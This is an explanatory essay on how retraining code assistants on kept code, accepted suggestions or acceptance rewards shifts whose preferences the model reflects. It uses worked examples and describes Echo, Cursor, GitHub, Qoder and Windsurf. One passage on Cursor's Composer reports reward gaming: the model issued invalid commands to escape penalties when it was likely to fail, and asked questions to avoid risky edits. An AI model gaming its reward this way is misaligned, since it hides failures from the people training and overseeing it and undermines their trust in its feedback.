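Selectivity is harder to measure because nobody can observe what a user would have written if a suggestion had not appeared. The assistant could estimate it by also proposing A or B at random. The selective programmer, who usually prefers B, would accept 62 percent of B suggestions and 26 percent of A suggestions, while the indiscriminate programmer would accept 30 percent of each. Random proposals also help when the model's usual rate of A is close to the user's own, because the formula for s would otherwise divide by a number close to zero.

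Reliable estimates for individual users need a fair amount of data. To detect the indiscriminate programmer's shift from 30 to 48 percent four times in five, a test would need about 110 naming choices with suggestions and 110 without, assuming the choices are independent. Copilot users in the study by Ziegler and colleagues accepted an average of more than 31 suggestions a day, which implies that they saw roughly 115. Only some of those would involve a given convention.

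Hiding suggestions also makes the assistant less useful for a while, but existing products already hide many. According to *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*, JetBrains' assistant shows only a third of the completions that still match the code when they are ready. It doesn't choose them at random, so the code users write when a completion is hidden isn't a fair comparison for the code they write when one is shown.

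A more serious problem is that programmers try to keep names consistent within a file. If the assistant suggests `userName` at the top, the programmer may use the same style further down, where the assistant hides its suggestions. The code written with and without suggestions would then look too similar, and the estimate of susceptibility would be too low. Switching suggestions on or off for a whole file or project would reduce the problem but would require more data.

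Psychologists have used parts of this design outside programming. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. They changed 32.7 percent of their answers when the AI disagreed and 0.3 percent when it agreed. Comparing answers before and after people see the AI's gives a direct estimate of how easily each person is influenced, but people who have already committed to an answer may be harder to influence than a programmer who sees the suggestion first.

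*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* also began by recording people's choices without AI. It then randomly assigned participants to see recommendations that reinforced gender stereotypes, challenged them, or were neutral. The first kind increased participants' bias, and the second reversed it.

### When influence is learning

Being influenced can benefit the user. A programmer who sees a safer way to query a database and adopts it has learned something, and so has a newcomer who picks up a project's naming convention. An estimate of s would count both as susceptible. Many of the programmers who revised their code in the experiment by Li and colleagues may have improved it, since the solution they saw was correct.

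Where there is an independent standard, such as a test or a security review, researchers can check whether users follow good suggestions more readily than bad ones, as someone learning with good judgment should. They can also see how users perform without the assistant after using it. One experiment in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* tested whether people who had classified images with a biased system's recommendations would repeat its errors once the recommendations were removed. If a programmer's unaided code is better after using an assistant than before, the influence was probably learning.

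Opinions and naming styles have no such standard, but varying the content still helps. The two assistants in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment moved people by similar amounts in opposite directions. Each may have raised points that its users hadn't considered, but they can't both have brought people closer to the right answer. The shift also appeared from the first sentence instead of building as arguments accumulated, and most participants didn't think the assistant had affected their argument. Jakesch and colleagues conclude that new information can't fully explain the effect.

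Even beneficial influence is a problem for retraining, because a company that sees only the kept code can't tell whether the user judged the suggestion to be better or just accepted it without evaluating it.

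## Training on all the code users keep

When a company retrains its suggestion model on all the code that users keep, the users who are hardest to influence have the most effect, per line of code, on what the model ends up suggesting. Easily influenced users may supply just as much code, but much of it repeats what the model proposed. This result assumes that people respond to a suggestion by copying it in place of what they would have written, and it can fail if they respond in some other way.

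### The stable point with different users

Suppose that user i has an own preference bᵢ and a susceptibility sᵢ. The share of convention A in that user's kept code is

(1 − sᵢ)bᵢ + sᵢθ,

as in the example with identical users. Retraining produces a model that matches the average of everyone's kept code. Each user counts in that average according to their data weight, wᵢ, which is their share of the training data. Without any reweighting, this depends only on how much code each user supplies. Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *PROFL*, use the same weighting when many devices or organizations train one model together. The next model is then

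θₜ₊₁ = Σwᵢ(1 − sᵢ)bᵢ + θₜ Σwᵢsᵢ.

At the stable point, the old and new models are the same, so both can be written θ*. Collecting the terms in θ* gives θ*(1 − Σwᵢsᵢ) on one side. The weights add up to 1, so 1 − Σwᵢsᵢ equals Σwᵢ(1 − sᵢ), and

θ* = Σwᵢ(1 − sᵢ)bᵢ / Σwᵢ(1 − sᵢ).

The stable point is therefore a weighted average of the users' own preferences. User i's influence share is wᵢ(1 − sᵢ) divided by the sum of that quantity over all users.

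Take two groups that supply equal amounts of code. Experienced users would always write B on their own (b = 0) and have a susceptibility of 0.2. Novices would always write A (b = 1) and have a susceptibility of 0.8. As before, the numbers are illustrative and describe no real assistant. The stable point is

(0.5 × 0.8 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 1) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.2.

The average of the two groups' own preferences is 0.5, but experienced users have an influence share of 80 percent and novices 20 percent. The table starts with a model trained on code that both groups wrote before they had an assistant.

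| | Model proposes A | Experienced users keep A | Novices keep A |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 50% | 10% | 60% |
| After 1 round | 35% | 7% | 48% |
| After 2 rounds | 27.5% | 5.5% | 42% |
| After 3 rounds | 23.8% | 4.8% | 39% |
| Stable point | 20% | 4% | 36% |

The average of the last two columns in each row gives the next model. The first model is an even compromise between the two groups, and retraining moves it toward the experienced users even though nobody's preference has changed. At the stable point, novices write their preferred convention only 36 percent of the time, while experienced users still write theirs 96 percent of the time.

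### Copied and independent choices

To see why, suppose each group names 100 variables, and susceptibility is the probability that a user copies the model on any one of them. Experienced users then make 80 choices of their own, all B, and novices make 20 of their own, all A, so 20 of the 100 independent choices are A. Users copy the model for the other 100 variables. If the model also proposes A 20 percent of the time, the copied choices have the same mix as the independent ones, and retraining changes nothing. Copied choices match the model whatever mix it proposes, so they don't affect where retraining stops.

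A group may need to supply much more code to make up for high susceptibility. Novices in the example would have to supply four times as much as experienced users to have equal influence. If they supplied 54 percent of the kept code, as short-tenure developers do in the Microsoft illustration, their share of influence would rise only from 20 to 23 percent.

Differences in how much people use an assistant can be far larger, as with the 17-fold gap in token use among Cursor's users. If a user with a susceptibility of 0.8 supplies 17 times as much code as a user with a susceptibility of 0.2, the heavier user has more than four times as much influence. Heavy users may therefore have the most influence overall, even though the least susceptible users have the most per line of code.

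Differences in susceptibility don't move the stable point unless they go along with differences in preference. The distance between the stable point and the average own preference is

θ* − b̄ = −Cov(s, b) / (1 − s̄),

where b̄ and s̄ are averages weighted by data, and Cov(s, b) is the covariance of susceptibility and preference, which is positive when more susceptible users tend to prefer A. In the example the covariance is 0.15 and the average susceptibility is 0.5, so the stable point is 0.3 below the average preference. If susceptibility had nothing to do with naming preferences, the covariance would be zero and the model would settle at the average.

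The labels "experienced" and "novice" are also only illustrative, since it is unclear which group is easier to influence. If experienced developers cared less about names and accepted whatever the assistant proposed, they would lose influence instead of the novices.

### The same formula in models of opinion change

The influence share is a special case of a formula for the Friedkin-Johnsen model of social influence. Tian, Fontan and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical models for distributed social power perception in Friedkin-Johnsen influence networks*, define a person's social power as the contribution of that person's initial opinion to everybody's final opinions, as a share of the total. It generally depends on who listens to whom. But if everyone listens equally to everyone, their formula reduces to

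(1 − sᵢ) / Σ(1 − sⱼ),

which is the influence share of a user when all users supply the same amount of code. The suggestion model plays the part of the group average. Programmers who have never met influence one another through it, since each of them sees suggestions based on what all of them wrote.

The influence share assumes that users' own preferences last. *Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* (2020) attributes people's attachment to their initial opinions to outside factors that influenced the group in the past and still have an effect. For a programmer, these could be a first job or a project's style guide.

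In extreme cases, a few stubborn people can determine the outcome alone. *Absolute centrality in a signed Friedkin-Johnsen based model* (2024) compares stubbornness in a close-knit group to the veto of the permanent members of the United Nations Security Council. Once some members of the group are stubborn, the others' opinions no longer affect the outcome. *Opinion Dynamics with Varying Susceptibility to Persuasion via Non-Convex Local Search* (Abebe, Chan and colleagues, 2020) points out that someone who wanted the lowest possible opinions and could set everyone's susceptibility freely would make the person with the lowest opinion completely resistant to persuasion and everyone else completely compliant.

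The same would happen with a suggestion model. If one programmer in a hundred ignored all suggestions and the other 99 copied every one, the stable point would be that one programmer's preference. The model would approach it slowly, because only 1 percent of the training data would be independent of the model. Closing half the gap would take 69 rounds.

*Opinion Dynamics with Varying Susceptibility to Persuasion* (Abebe, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of this work, introduced the problem of changing a group's final opinions by changing how susceptible its members are instead of what they think. An assistant's designers can do this unintentionally. For example, a longer delay before suggestions appear might give novices time to choose a name themselves. If that lowered their susceptibility from 0.8 to 0.5, the stable point in the two-group example would rise from 0.2 to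 0.38, even with the same users supplying the same amounts of code.

### What easily influenced users preserve

Easily influenced users have little effect on where the model ends up, but they do slow it down. The rule for retraining implies that

θₜ₊₁ − θ* = (Σwᵢsᵢ)(θₜ − θ*),

so each round multiplies the gap to the stable point by the average susceptibility. In the two-group example this is 0.5, and 12.5 percent of the original gap remains after three rounds. If all users had a susceptibility of 0.8, 51 percent would remain. The code that easily influenced users send back carries the old model's habits into the new one.

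This effect becomes permanent if some of the training data always comes from the same original model. A company might do this to stop new versions from losing old abilities. Let θ₀ be the rate at which the original model proposes A, and λ its fixed share of the training data. The original model's weight in the stable point is then

λ / (λ + (1 − λ)Σwᵢ(1 − sᵢ)).

This is the influence share of an additional user who supplies a share λ of the data, prefers θ₀ and ignores all suggestions. With λ = 0.1, the original model has a weight of 18 percent in the two-group example, and would have 36 percent if everyone had a susceptibility of 0.8. Its weight exceeds its 10 percent share of the data because the users' code also contains copies of suggestions that it helped to shape. If the original model proposed A 90 percent of the time, the stable point in the two-group example would rise from 0.2 to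 0.33. By contrast, the growing pool of old data in Hardt's analysis only slows the approach to the stable point.

An example from Abebe and colleagues shows how much the resistance of one central participant can matter. In their network, the others are connected only to one central person, who has a high opinion but almost no resistance to theirs. They have low opinions and slightly more resistance, so at first the sum of everyone's final opinions is close to zero. Giving one of the outer people the highest possible opinion, 1, raises the sum to only about 1. Making the central person completely resistant raises the sum to nearly the number of people in the network. A shared suggestion model is in a similar central position, with λ as its resistance.

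### Why the average response determines whether retraining settles

The condition for retraining to converge, introduced earlier for a single population, limits how strongly the data can respond to the model. When users share a model, the limit applies to the weighted average of their responses. If the model's rate of A rises by one percentage point, the share of A in user i's kept code rises by sᵢ points, and the share in the pooled data rises by Σwᵢsᵢ points. Retraining can therefore still converge when one group is unusually responsive, if the others respond little.

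*Multi-agent Performative Prediction with Greedy Deployment and Consensus Seeking Agents* (Li, Yau and Wai, 2022) proved a general version of this for servers that each have their own users but train a common model. If the average sensitivity is below the usual limit, there is exactly one stable point, even if some servers' users exceed it. If the average is at or above the limit, retraining can diverge.

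They also simulated 25 servers estimating the mean of numbers that shifted in response to the estimate. The limit on average sensitivity in this problem was 1. Training converged at 0.9 and diverged at 1.01 and above. A server whose own users had a sensitivity of 1.01 diverged when it trained alone. In the naming example, no user's susceptibility can exceed 1, so retraining converges if at least one user who supplies data has a susceptibility below 1.

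*Federated Bilevel Performative Prediction* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to nested training problems, such as tuning a model's settings while also training the model. The condition for convergence again depends on weighted averages. In an experiment with 20 simulated participants classifying product reviews, making equally sensitive participants differ in sensitivity, while keeping the same average, had only a minor effect on accuracy and on how the training converged.

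But those overall measures don't show whose data the model fits best. In the naming example, two groups with a susceptibility of 0.5 each would have the same average as groups at 0.2 and 0.8. Retraining would close the gap at the same speed in both cases, but it would end at 0.5 in the first and at 0.2 in the second.

### When the more responsive group moves the model

*Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a case that seems to contradict the influence-share formula. Applicants from two groups have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and those who score 0.5 or more are qualified. A model accepts everyone above a cutoff, θ. In response, applicants can raise their scores by 0.2θ in group a and 0.01θ in group b. Group a makes up 70 percent of the population. After each round, the company chooses the cutoff that classifies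 the most applicants correctly.

Group a, the more responsive group, moves the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.625, where it settles. By then, its members have raised their scores by 0.125, so those who started at 0.5 are exactly at the cutoff, and the model classifies the whole group correctly. Scores in group b have hardly changed, so its qualified members who started below about 0.62 fall short of the cutoff, and accuracy for that group is 0.88.

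A programmer who copies suggestions moves from b toward θ by s(θ − b), which is zero when the model already matches the programmer's own preference, whereas an applicant in group a adds 0.2θ to the score whatever the applicant's starting point. Even when the cutoff is exactly right for the original scores, group a's response makes it wrong. The applicants' responses add something new to the data, and the group that responds most adds most of it.

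Group size also matters, because the company maximizes the number of correct decisions and so sets the cutoff that suits the larger group, not one between the two groups' ideal cutoffs. If group b made up 70 percent, the cutoff would settle near 0.505, and group b would have perfect accuracy instead of group a. To separate the effect of the response from that of size, suppose that the groups were equally large and the company averaged their ideal cutoffs. The stable cutoff would then be 0.559, and group a's response would account for 95 percent of the rise from 0.5.

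The simulation by Li, Yau and Wai also uses responses that add to the data. Server i's numbers have an average of z̄ᵢ + εᵢθ, where z̄ᵢ is their average without any influence from the model and εᵢ is the sensitivity. For n servers with an average sensitivity of ε̄, the stable point is

Σz̄ᵢ / [n(1 − ε̄)].

Each server's uninfluenced average counts equally, however sensitive its users are, because the model's influence adds to that average without replacing any of it. The stable point can also be far from what anyone would have produced alone. All the servers in the simulation had an uninfluenced average of 10, so with an average sensitivity of 0.9 the stable point is 100. When people copy the model instead, the stable point always lies between the lowest and highest of their own preferences.

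For naming conventions, copying seems the more realistic assumption, since a programmer either keeps the proposed name or writes another. But some programmers might respond in the other way, such as by writing longer comments because the assistant then completes their code better, even if the model suggests only short ones. A model retrained on their files would learn this habit mostly from those who had adapted to the assistant the most.

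### Systems that learn from kept code

Echo, a system Tencent developed for its code assistant CodeBuddy, comes close to training on all kept code (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026, *Echo*). When the assistant receives a request for a suggestion, the system records the code before and after the cursor. It then tracks the code between them until the programmer goes to another file or changes the surrounding code. The system uses whatever is there at that point as the right answer to the original request, whether the programmer accepted the suggestion, edited it or typed something else.

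A large language model then cuts this code down to the piece that the programmer needed at the moment of the request. Further checks remove invalid or unsafe code. The team also includes fewer very short and very long examples and more of medium length. It limits edits to which a language model assigns very low probability, such as large pasted blocks. About one example in eleven trains the model to suggest nothing. A user's data weight in Echo therefore depends on more than how much code the user writes.

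CodeBuddy had more than 10,000 daily users at Tencent Cloud, who each made an average of 273 requests a day. Over five months of improvements to the system, their acceptance rate rose from 25.7 to 35.7 percent. The main experiments used a fixed set of 50,000 examples, so the gain probably came more from better data preparation than from repeated retraining.

Dong and colleagues treat the final code as verified because the programmer is responsible for it. That responsibility is a good reason to expect the code to work, but a weaker reason to think it reflects the programmer's own preferences. They do warn that final code may be a temporary compromise, such as a quick workaround.

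The assistant's share of all the code users wrote in a session, which rose from 35.2 to 38.3 percent, roughly indicates how much copying there could be. If suggestions affect code only when users accept them, and users accept suggestions that fit their preferences at least as readily as others, average susceptibility across all the code is at most about 0.38. A full round of retraining would then close more than 60 percent of the gap to the stable point. The experiments with opinionated writing assistants cast doubt on the first assumption.

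The overall acceptance rate can rise even when the model suits one group less well. In the two-group example, suppose users accept every suggestion that fits and accept the others at a rate equal to their susceptibility. As the model moves from 0.5 to the stable point of 0.2, overall acceptance rises from 75 to 84 percent. Acceptance rises from 60 to 84 percent among experienced users but falls from 90 to 84 percent among novices, because the model now rarely proposes the convention they prefer.

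Echo also raised acceptance among users outside the company, from 25.0 to 37.6 percent. The training data came from developers at Tencent Cloud, so the outside users had an influence share of zero. Evidently a model can become more useful to people whose choices weren't used to train it, at least when both groups want similar code.

#### Composer

Cursor trains Composer, the model behind its coding agent, differently. Cursor's *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026), by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current model, turns users' responses into rewards, and adjusts the model to earn higher rewards. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse.

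In a comparison between versions of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits remained in users' projects 2.28 percent more often after this training, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The model also found ways to earn rewards without doing better work. At first Cursor discarded any example in which the agent had issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue one when it was likely to fail at a task. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor changed the rewards to correct both habits.

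Cursor tries to train each version only on responses to that version, because older data makes the training harder. In the naming example, using only fresh data lets the old model's influence fade as quickly as the users' susceptibility allows. Seven full rounds would reduce the gap to less than 1 percent of its original size, taking about a day and a half at one round every five hours. But Composer's updates adjust the existing model rather than fitting a new one to the latest data, so a real preference would probably take longer to change.

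The influence-share formula also doesn't apply directly to Composer. Echo trains its model on the code a programmer ended up with, including any names the programmer replaced. Composer is trained on a reward, which only measures how well the agent's own proposal did. If a programmer would leave either `userName` or `user_name` in place, both names earn the same reward, so that programmer's response doesn't train the model to favor either one.

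## Training only on accepted suggestions, or rewarding acceptance

A user's control over a model that learns from acceptances depends on how much more readily the user accepts one kind of suggestion than another. Accepting many suggestions gives little control by itself, and someone who accepts everything has no effect on which way the model moves, even if that person supplies a large share of the data. This is true whether the company trains the model to imitate accepted suggestions or rewards it for each acceptance. The result changes if the company trains on accepted suggestions as users later edited them, because the edits contain some of the users' own choices.

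### Imitating accepted suggestions

Suppose a company collects the suggestions that users accepted, exactly as the model proposed them, and trains the next model to imitate them. The data contain no rejected suggestions and none of the code that users wrote instead. The odds of convention A (`userName`) are the number of times the model proposes A for each time it proposes B. One round of retraining gives

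new odds of A = old odds of A × (acceptance rate of A / acceptance rate of B),

where each rate is an average over all the suggestions of that kind that users see. If users accept A even slightly more often than B, A gains in every round until the model proposes almost nothing else. Training on all kept code usually leads to a compromise, but here one convention takes over.

In the following illustration, novices mildly prefer A, experienced users strongly prefer B, and everyone sees the same number of suggestions. The figures do not come from a real assistant.

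| | Share of users | Accept A | Accept B | Overall, if the model proposes both equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 60% | 35% | 31% | 33% |
| Experienced users | 40% | 16% | 36% | 26% |
| Everyone | 100% | 27.4% | 33.0% | 30.2% |

Each round multiplies the odds of A by 27.4/33.0, or 0.83. A model that starts by proposing A half the time proposes it 45 percent of the time after one round, 28 percent after five and about 13.5 percent after ten. A eventually disappears even though novices, who prefer it, are the majority, accept more often overall and supply 66 percent of the accepted suggestions in the first round.

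Most of what novices contribute cancels out, because they accept A and B at almost the same rate. A group's pull on the outcome is

number of users × suggestions shown to each × (acceptance rate of A − acceptance rate of B).

For every 100 suggestions of each kind, novices accept A 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 more times than B, and experienced users accept B 0.4 × 20 = 8 more times than A. A would get more acceptances overall only if novices made up more than five-sixths of all users. For a user who always wants the same convention, the difference between the acceptance rates for A and B is that user's selectivity. If a user wants A on a share b of occasions and the model can't tell which ones, the difference is selectivity × (2b − 1), which is zero for someone who wants each convention half the time.

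Users who accept everything slow the change, since they bring the two average acceptance rates closer. If they made up half of all users, and the other half had the same mix of novices and experienced users as before, the average acceptance rates would be 63.7 percent for A and 66.5 percent for B. The model would still propose A 39 percent of the time after ten rounds.

As with training on all kept code, overall acceptance rises (from 30.2 to 33 percent) while acceptance among novices falls (from 33 to 31).

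A convention can disappear even when all users have the same tastes. The selective programmer in the earlier example would write A 30 percent of the time, and accepts 26 percent of A suggestions and 62 percent of B suggestions. If everyone were like that and the model began by suggesting A 50 percent of the time, one round of retraining would lower that to 30 percent, which is what the users want. Further rounds would lower it to 16 percent and then 7.

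Real models take the surrounding code as input, which limits this effect. If a file already contains names in style A, its author will probably accept A more often, and the model can learn to propose A in such files and B in others. The takeover is most likely where the surrounding code doesn't show which style the author prefers, as in an empty file.

#### Published versions of this result

Researchers call this method success conditioning, because the new model imitates what the old one did when it succeeded. In *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, Brun and Sun (2026) study a rule that multiplies the probability of each action by its success rate and divides it by the average success rate. If success means acceptance, this is the same as the rule above. They prove that repeated rounds lead to the highest success rate possible using only actions the first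 model sometimes took. So this method can't introduce a convention that the first model never proposed, even if every user would prefer it. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (2021) had already analyzed an equivalent update.

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) shows that how far one round of training moves the model depends on how much success rates differ between actions. In Russo's example, two options succeed 49.5 and 50.5 percent of the time, and one round achieves only 1 percent of the possible improvement. In the naming example, the first round raises average acceptance from 30.2 to about 30.5 percent. Russo also proves that exact success conditioning never lowers the average success rate, but the rate for novices can still fall.

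Image generators can have a similar loop. Midjourney shows four pictures for each request, and the user picks one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB contains the enlarged pictures, and other developers can train on it. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) proved that if everyone has the same taste, a model retrained only on such picks ends up producing only the kinds of picture that people like best.

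*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) allows users' tastes to differ. When users choose from a very large number of candidates, the model converges on whatever has the highest utility averaged over users. In the naming example, average acceptance corresponds to this average utility. The paper also shows that a small change in tastes can produce a completely different outcome. In the naming example, B takes over if 83 percent of users are novices, but A takes over at 84 percent.

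Mixing fixed reference data into every round can prevent this all-or-nothing outcome. If 10 percent of the training data in the 60/40 example always came from the original model, which proposed each convention half the time, A's share would settle at 22 percent. Zhao and colleagues prove that the loop is stable with enough reference data. When users choose between two candidates, their proof requires more than half of the data to come from the reference source.

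The starting model matters more if users' tastes change. In the 60/40 example, where tastes are fixed, B wins from any starting model that sometimes proposes it. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, consider users whose preferences drift toward whatever the model produces. Without reference data, any option that starts far enough ahead in both the model's output and users' preferences takes over. With enough reference data, every starting point leads to the same outcome.

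### Training on accepted suggestions after users edit them

Users sometimes accept a suggestion and then correct it. GitHub's 2026 policy covers suggestions that users accepted or modified. A company could train on the final text of these and still ignore the suggestions that users rejected.

Even a few corrections can keep a convention from disappearing. Suppose all users would write A 30 percent of the time. They accept 90 percent of suggestions that fit their intention and 30 percent of those that don't, then rename half of the accepted names that don't fit. The share of A in the model's suggestions settles at 12.5 percent. Without the corrections it would fall to zero, and if the company trained on all kept code it would settle at 30 percent.

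To see what happens when users differ, suppose that they accept suggestions for the code as a whole and then fix some of the names. The names left in their accepted code follow the same formula as kept code, (1 − s)b + sθ, where s is susceptibility. Suppose also that a user's data weight is proportional to s, because people who don't mind the model's names accept more of its suggestions. A user's influence is the data weight multiplied by 1 − s, so it is proportional to

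s(1 − s).

This is largest, at 0.25, when susceptibility is 0.5. It falls to 0.16 at 0.2 or 0.8, and to about 0.05 at 0.05 or 0.95. People with intermediate susceptibility have the most influence because people who are hard to influence supply little data, and people who are very easy to influence supply a lot that mostly repeats the model's proposals.

In the standard example, the two groups have susceptibilities of 0.2 and 0.8, so they now have equal influence, and the model settles at 0.5 instead of 0.2. It also converges more slowly. The more susceptible group supplies four-fifths of the data, so the average susceptibility, weighted by data, is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. After each round, 68 percent of the gap to the stable point remains, compared with 50 percent when the company trains on all kept code.

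This result depends on the susceptible group accepting four times as much code, but published acceptance rates differ far less. Dohmke and colleagues found that GitHub's most active developers accepted 26.2 percent of suggestions and its least active accepted 31.9 percent. If the susceptible group accepted at the higher rate and the other group at the lower, and both saw equal numbers of suggestions, the stable point would be only 0.23. Acceptance may not rise with susceptibility at all, as in the earlier example of two programmers who both accept 30 percent.

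Another way to use corrections is to compare them with the model's suggestions. Alibaba Cloud's *The Next Evolution Toward Intelligent Editing* describes how the company does this on a 24-hour cycle for its coding tool, Qoder. The editor records whether a user accepts every edit in a suggested series, changes the later ones, or rejects them all. If the model suggests `getName()` and the user changes it to `getDisplayName()`, the user's version becomes the preferred answer.

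Training then raises the probability of the preferred edit relative to the rejected one, but only at the first point where they differ. An earlier approach penalized the whole rejected series, including the correct steps, and made the model suggest edits too rarely. Alibaba Cloud reports a 65 percent higher acceptance rate with the new method. Each comparison needs both a preferred and a rejected edit. If the company takes both from the same user, someone who accepts everything unchanged supplies no comparisons and so has no influence.

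### Rewarding acceptance

Cursor Tab is the clearest public example of a model trained directly for acceptance. It predicts a programmer's next edit whenever they type a character or move the cursor. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day when Jackson and colleagues described the method in September 2025.

Cursor uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and training makes the more highly rewarded ones more likely. Unlike imitation of accepted suggestions, this method also learns from rejections, and it can teach the model when to suggest nothing. In a simplified example, Jackson and colleagues give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 if the model shows nothing. If the user will accept a suggestion with probability p, the average reward for showing it is

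0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

Showing the suggestion is therefore better than showing nothing only if p is above 25 percent. With rewards of 0.6 and −0.4, the threshold would be 40 percent. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and the possibility of jumping to another place in the code to suggest more edits.

As with Composer, each update needs responses to the current version, so Cursor has to release that version before it can train the next one. Releasing a version and collecting the data takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

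The resulting model makes 21 percent fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accept them at a 28 percent higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01, the number of accepted suggestions would be about the same if the number of requests stayed the same. The main benefit is fewer interruptions. If the previous acceptance rate was 30 percent, for example, unwanted suggestions fell by about 30 percent.

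Rewarding acceptance favors the same naming convention as imitation does. In the 60/40 example, a suggestion that uses A earns an average reward of 0.274 − 0.25 = 0.024, and one that uses B earns 0.08. A model that can't tell novices from experienced users therefore gets the highest average reward by always proposing B. Users who accept everything reward both conventions equally, so they again don't affect which convention the model shifts toward.

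Ferbach and colleagues explain part of this similarity. When users choose from a very large number of candidates, repeatedly imitating their choices is equivalent to a common kind of reinforcement learning that maximizes a reward but penalizes the model for moving away from its original behavior. After t rounds, the equivalent penalty is proportional to 1/t, so the original model has less influence with each round.

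A program that learns from acceptances also needs a rule for what counts as one. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open version of Cursor's approach, built on the coding tool Continue. The software records an acceptance when the user presses Tab, and a rejection when the user makes some other edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. It would therefore record a rejection if a programmer took eleven seconds to read a long suggestion or typed the suggested text by hand. It would record an acceptance even if the programmer deleted the accepted suggestion a minute later.

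### Why tolerant users have a weak pull

Users disagree about naming, which is a choice between two options, and also about features that vary by degree, such as how much code a suggestion contains. Cognition, the company behind the Windsurf editor, found in interviews that some users called a model too aggressive while others called the same model not bold enough. Its solution, described in *Windsurf Tab v2*, was to let users choose the level of aggressiveness.

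If a company instead trains one model for acceptance, it will settle on a compromise that favors less tolerant users. Let x be how bold the model's suggestions are, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let b now stand for the level a particular user likes best. Suppose the user's acceptance rate follows a bell curve around b,

acceptance rate = c · exp(−(x − b)² / 2τ²),

where c is the rate at the user's favorite level and τ is the user's tolerance. A large τ means that acceptance falls only slowly as the model moves away from b. If training adjusts x in small steps that raise average acceptance, the user's pull on the model is the slope of this curve,

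(b − x) × acceptance rate / τ².

For two users at the same distance from the model, pull is therefore proportional to acceptance divided by the square of tolerance. The more tolerant user accepts more suggestions but usually pulls the model less, because a small change in the model makes little difference to how often that user accepts.

Suppose there are two groups of equal size. Experienced users like cautious suggestions best (b = 0) and have a tolerance of 0.5, while novices like bold ones best (b = 1) and have a tolerance of 1. Each group accepts 40 percent of suggestions at its favorite level.

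| | Experienced users accept | Novices accept |
|---|---|---|
| Model halfway between them (x = 0.5) | 24% | 35% |
| Where training settles (x ≈ 0.16) | 38% | 28% |

At the halfway point, novices accept more, but experienced users have 2.7 times as much influence on the model. Training moves the model toward the experienced users until the two groups' influence is equal, and by then novices have the lower acceptance rate.

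Very low tolerance weakens a user's pull too. A user who rejects everything the model currently offers doesn't show it which direction would be better. For a given distance between the user and the model, the pull is strongest when τ is about 0.7 times that distance. If two equally large, equally tolerant groups are more than 2τ apart, average acceptance has two peaks. Small steps will then take the model to the peak nearer its starting point, and the other group will have little influence. Nobody appears to have published acceptance curves for individual users, so the bell shape is a convenient assumption.

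### How GitHub uses acceptance

GitHub's *The road to better completions* says that the company optimized the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, but later realized that this could favor large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also measures, among other things, how many accepted characters remain in the code. Its newer completion model raised the number of retained characters by 20 percent and the acceptance rate by 12 percent.

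GitHub says the reinforcement learning for this model rewards valid code that follows the project's style, fits the purpose of the file, and saves the programmer effort. An early version of the reward led the model to write overly long completions full of comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary comments. GitHub describes acceptance as a way to compare finished models on live users, and doesn't list it among the rewards.

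GitHub also uses acceptance rates to compare finished versions of its next-edit model. Over the summer of 2025 it tested nearly thirty candidates, and none was good enough to replace the version from May.

When a company uses acceptance rates to choose between finished models, users have the same relative influence as when it trains on accepted suggestions. If one candidate always proposed A and another always proposed B, the users in the 60/40 example would accept 27.4 percent of suggestions from the first and 33 percent from the second. The company would release the second, which would eliminate A after one test. Training on accepted suggestions would take about 25 rounds to reduce A from half of suggestions to less than 1 percent. But users can only choose between the candidates the company tests, so if every candidate favors the same convention, the test can't change it.

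Acceptance rates can also rise because a model suggests less. The table gives the changes that Cursor and GitHub reported for their edit models. The last column multiplies these changes together, assuming the number of requests stayed the same.

| Model | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, September 2025 | −21% | +28% | +1.1% |
| GitHub next edit, April 2025 | +17.9% | +10.0% | +29.7% |
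| GitHub next edit, May 2025 | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0.0% |
| GitHub next edit, November 2025 | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4.5% |

Only GitHub's April release greatly increased the number of suggestions that users accepted. The other three mostly removed suggestions that users would have rejected. That makes an assistant less distracting, but users who reject more suggestions than others will see fewer of them and have less influence on later training.

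Cognition argues that an acceptance rate can be too high, since a company could raise it by showing only the most obvious suggestions, perhaps one an hour. It decided to measure how much code the model helps people write. With the acceptance rate held constant, the new Windsurf model increased characters per prediction by an average of 54 percent.

### What companies leave out

In their descriptions, Cursor, GitHub and Alibaba Cloud don't mention weighting by user, limits on how much data one person can supply, or differences in acceptance between groups of users. Without this information, outsiders can't tell whose preferences shape a model.

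Zed's *We Rebuilt Zeta from the Training Data Up* reports a 30 percent better acceptance rate for the editor's new model, which Zed trained on nearly 100,000 examples that users had agreed to share. Because this rate is an average, it can't show on its own whether suggestions improved for every user.

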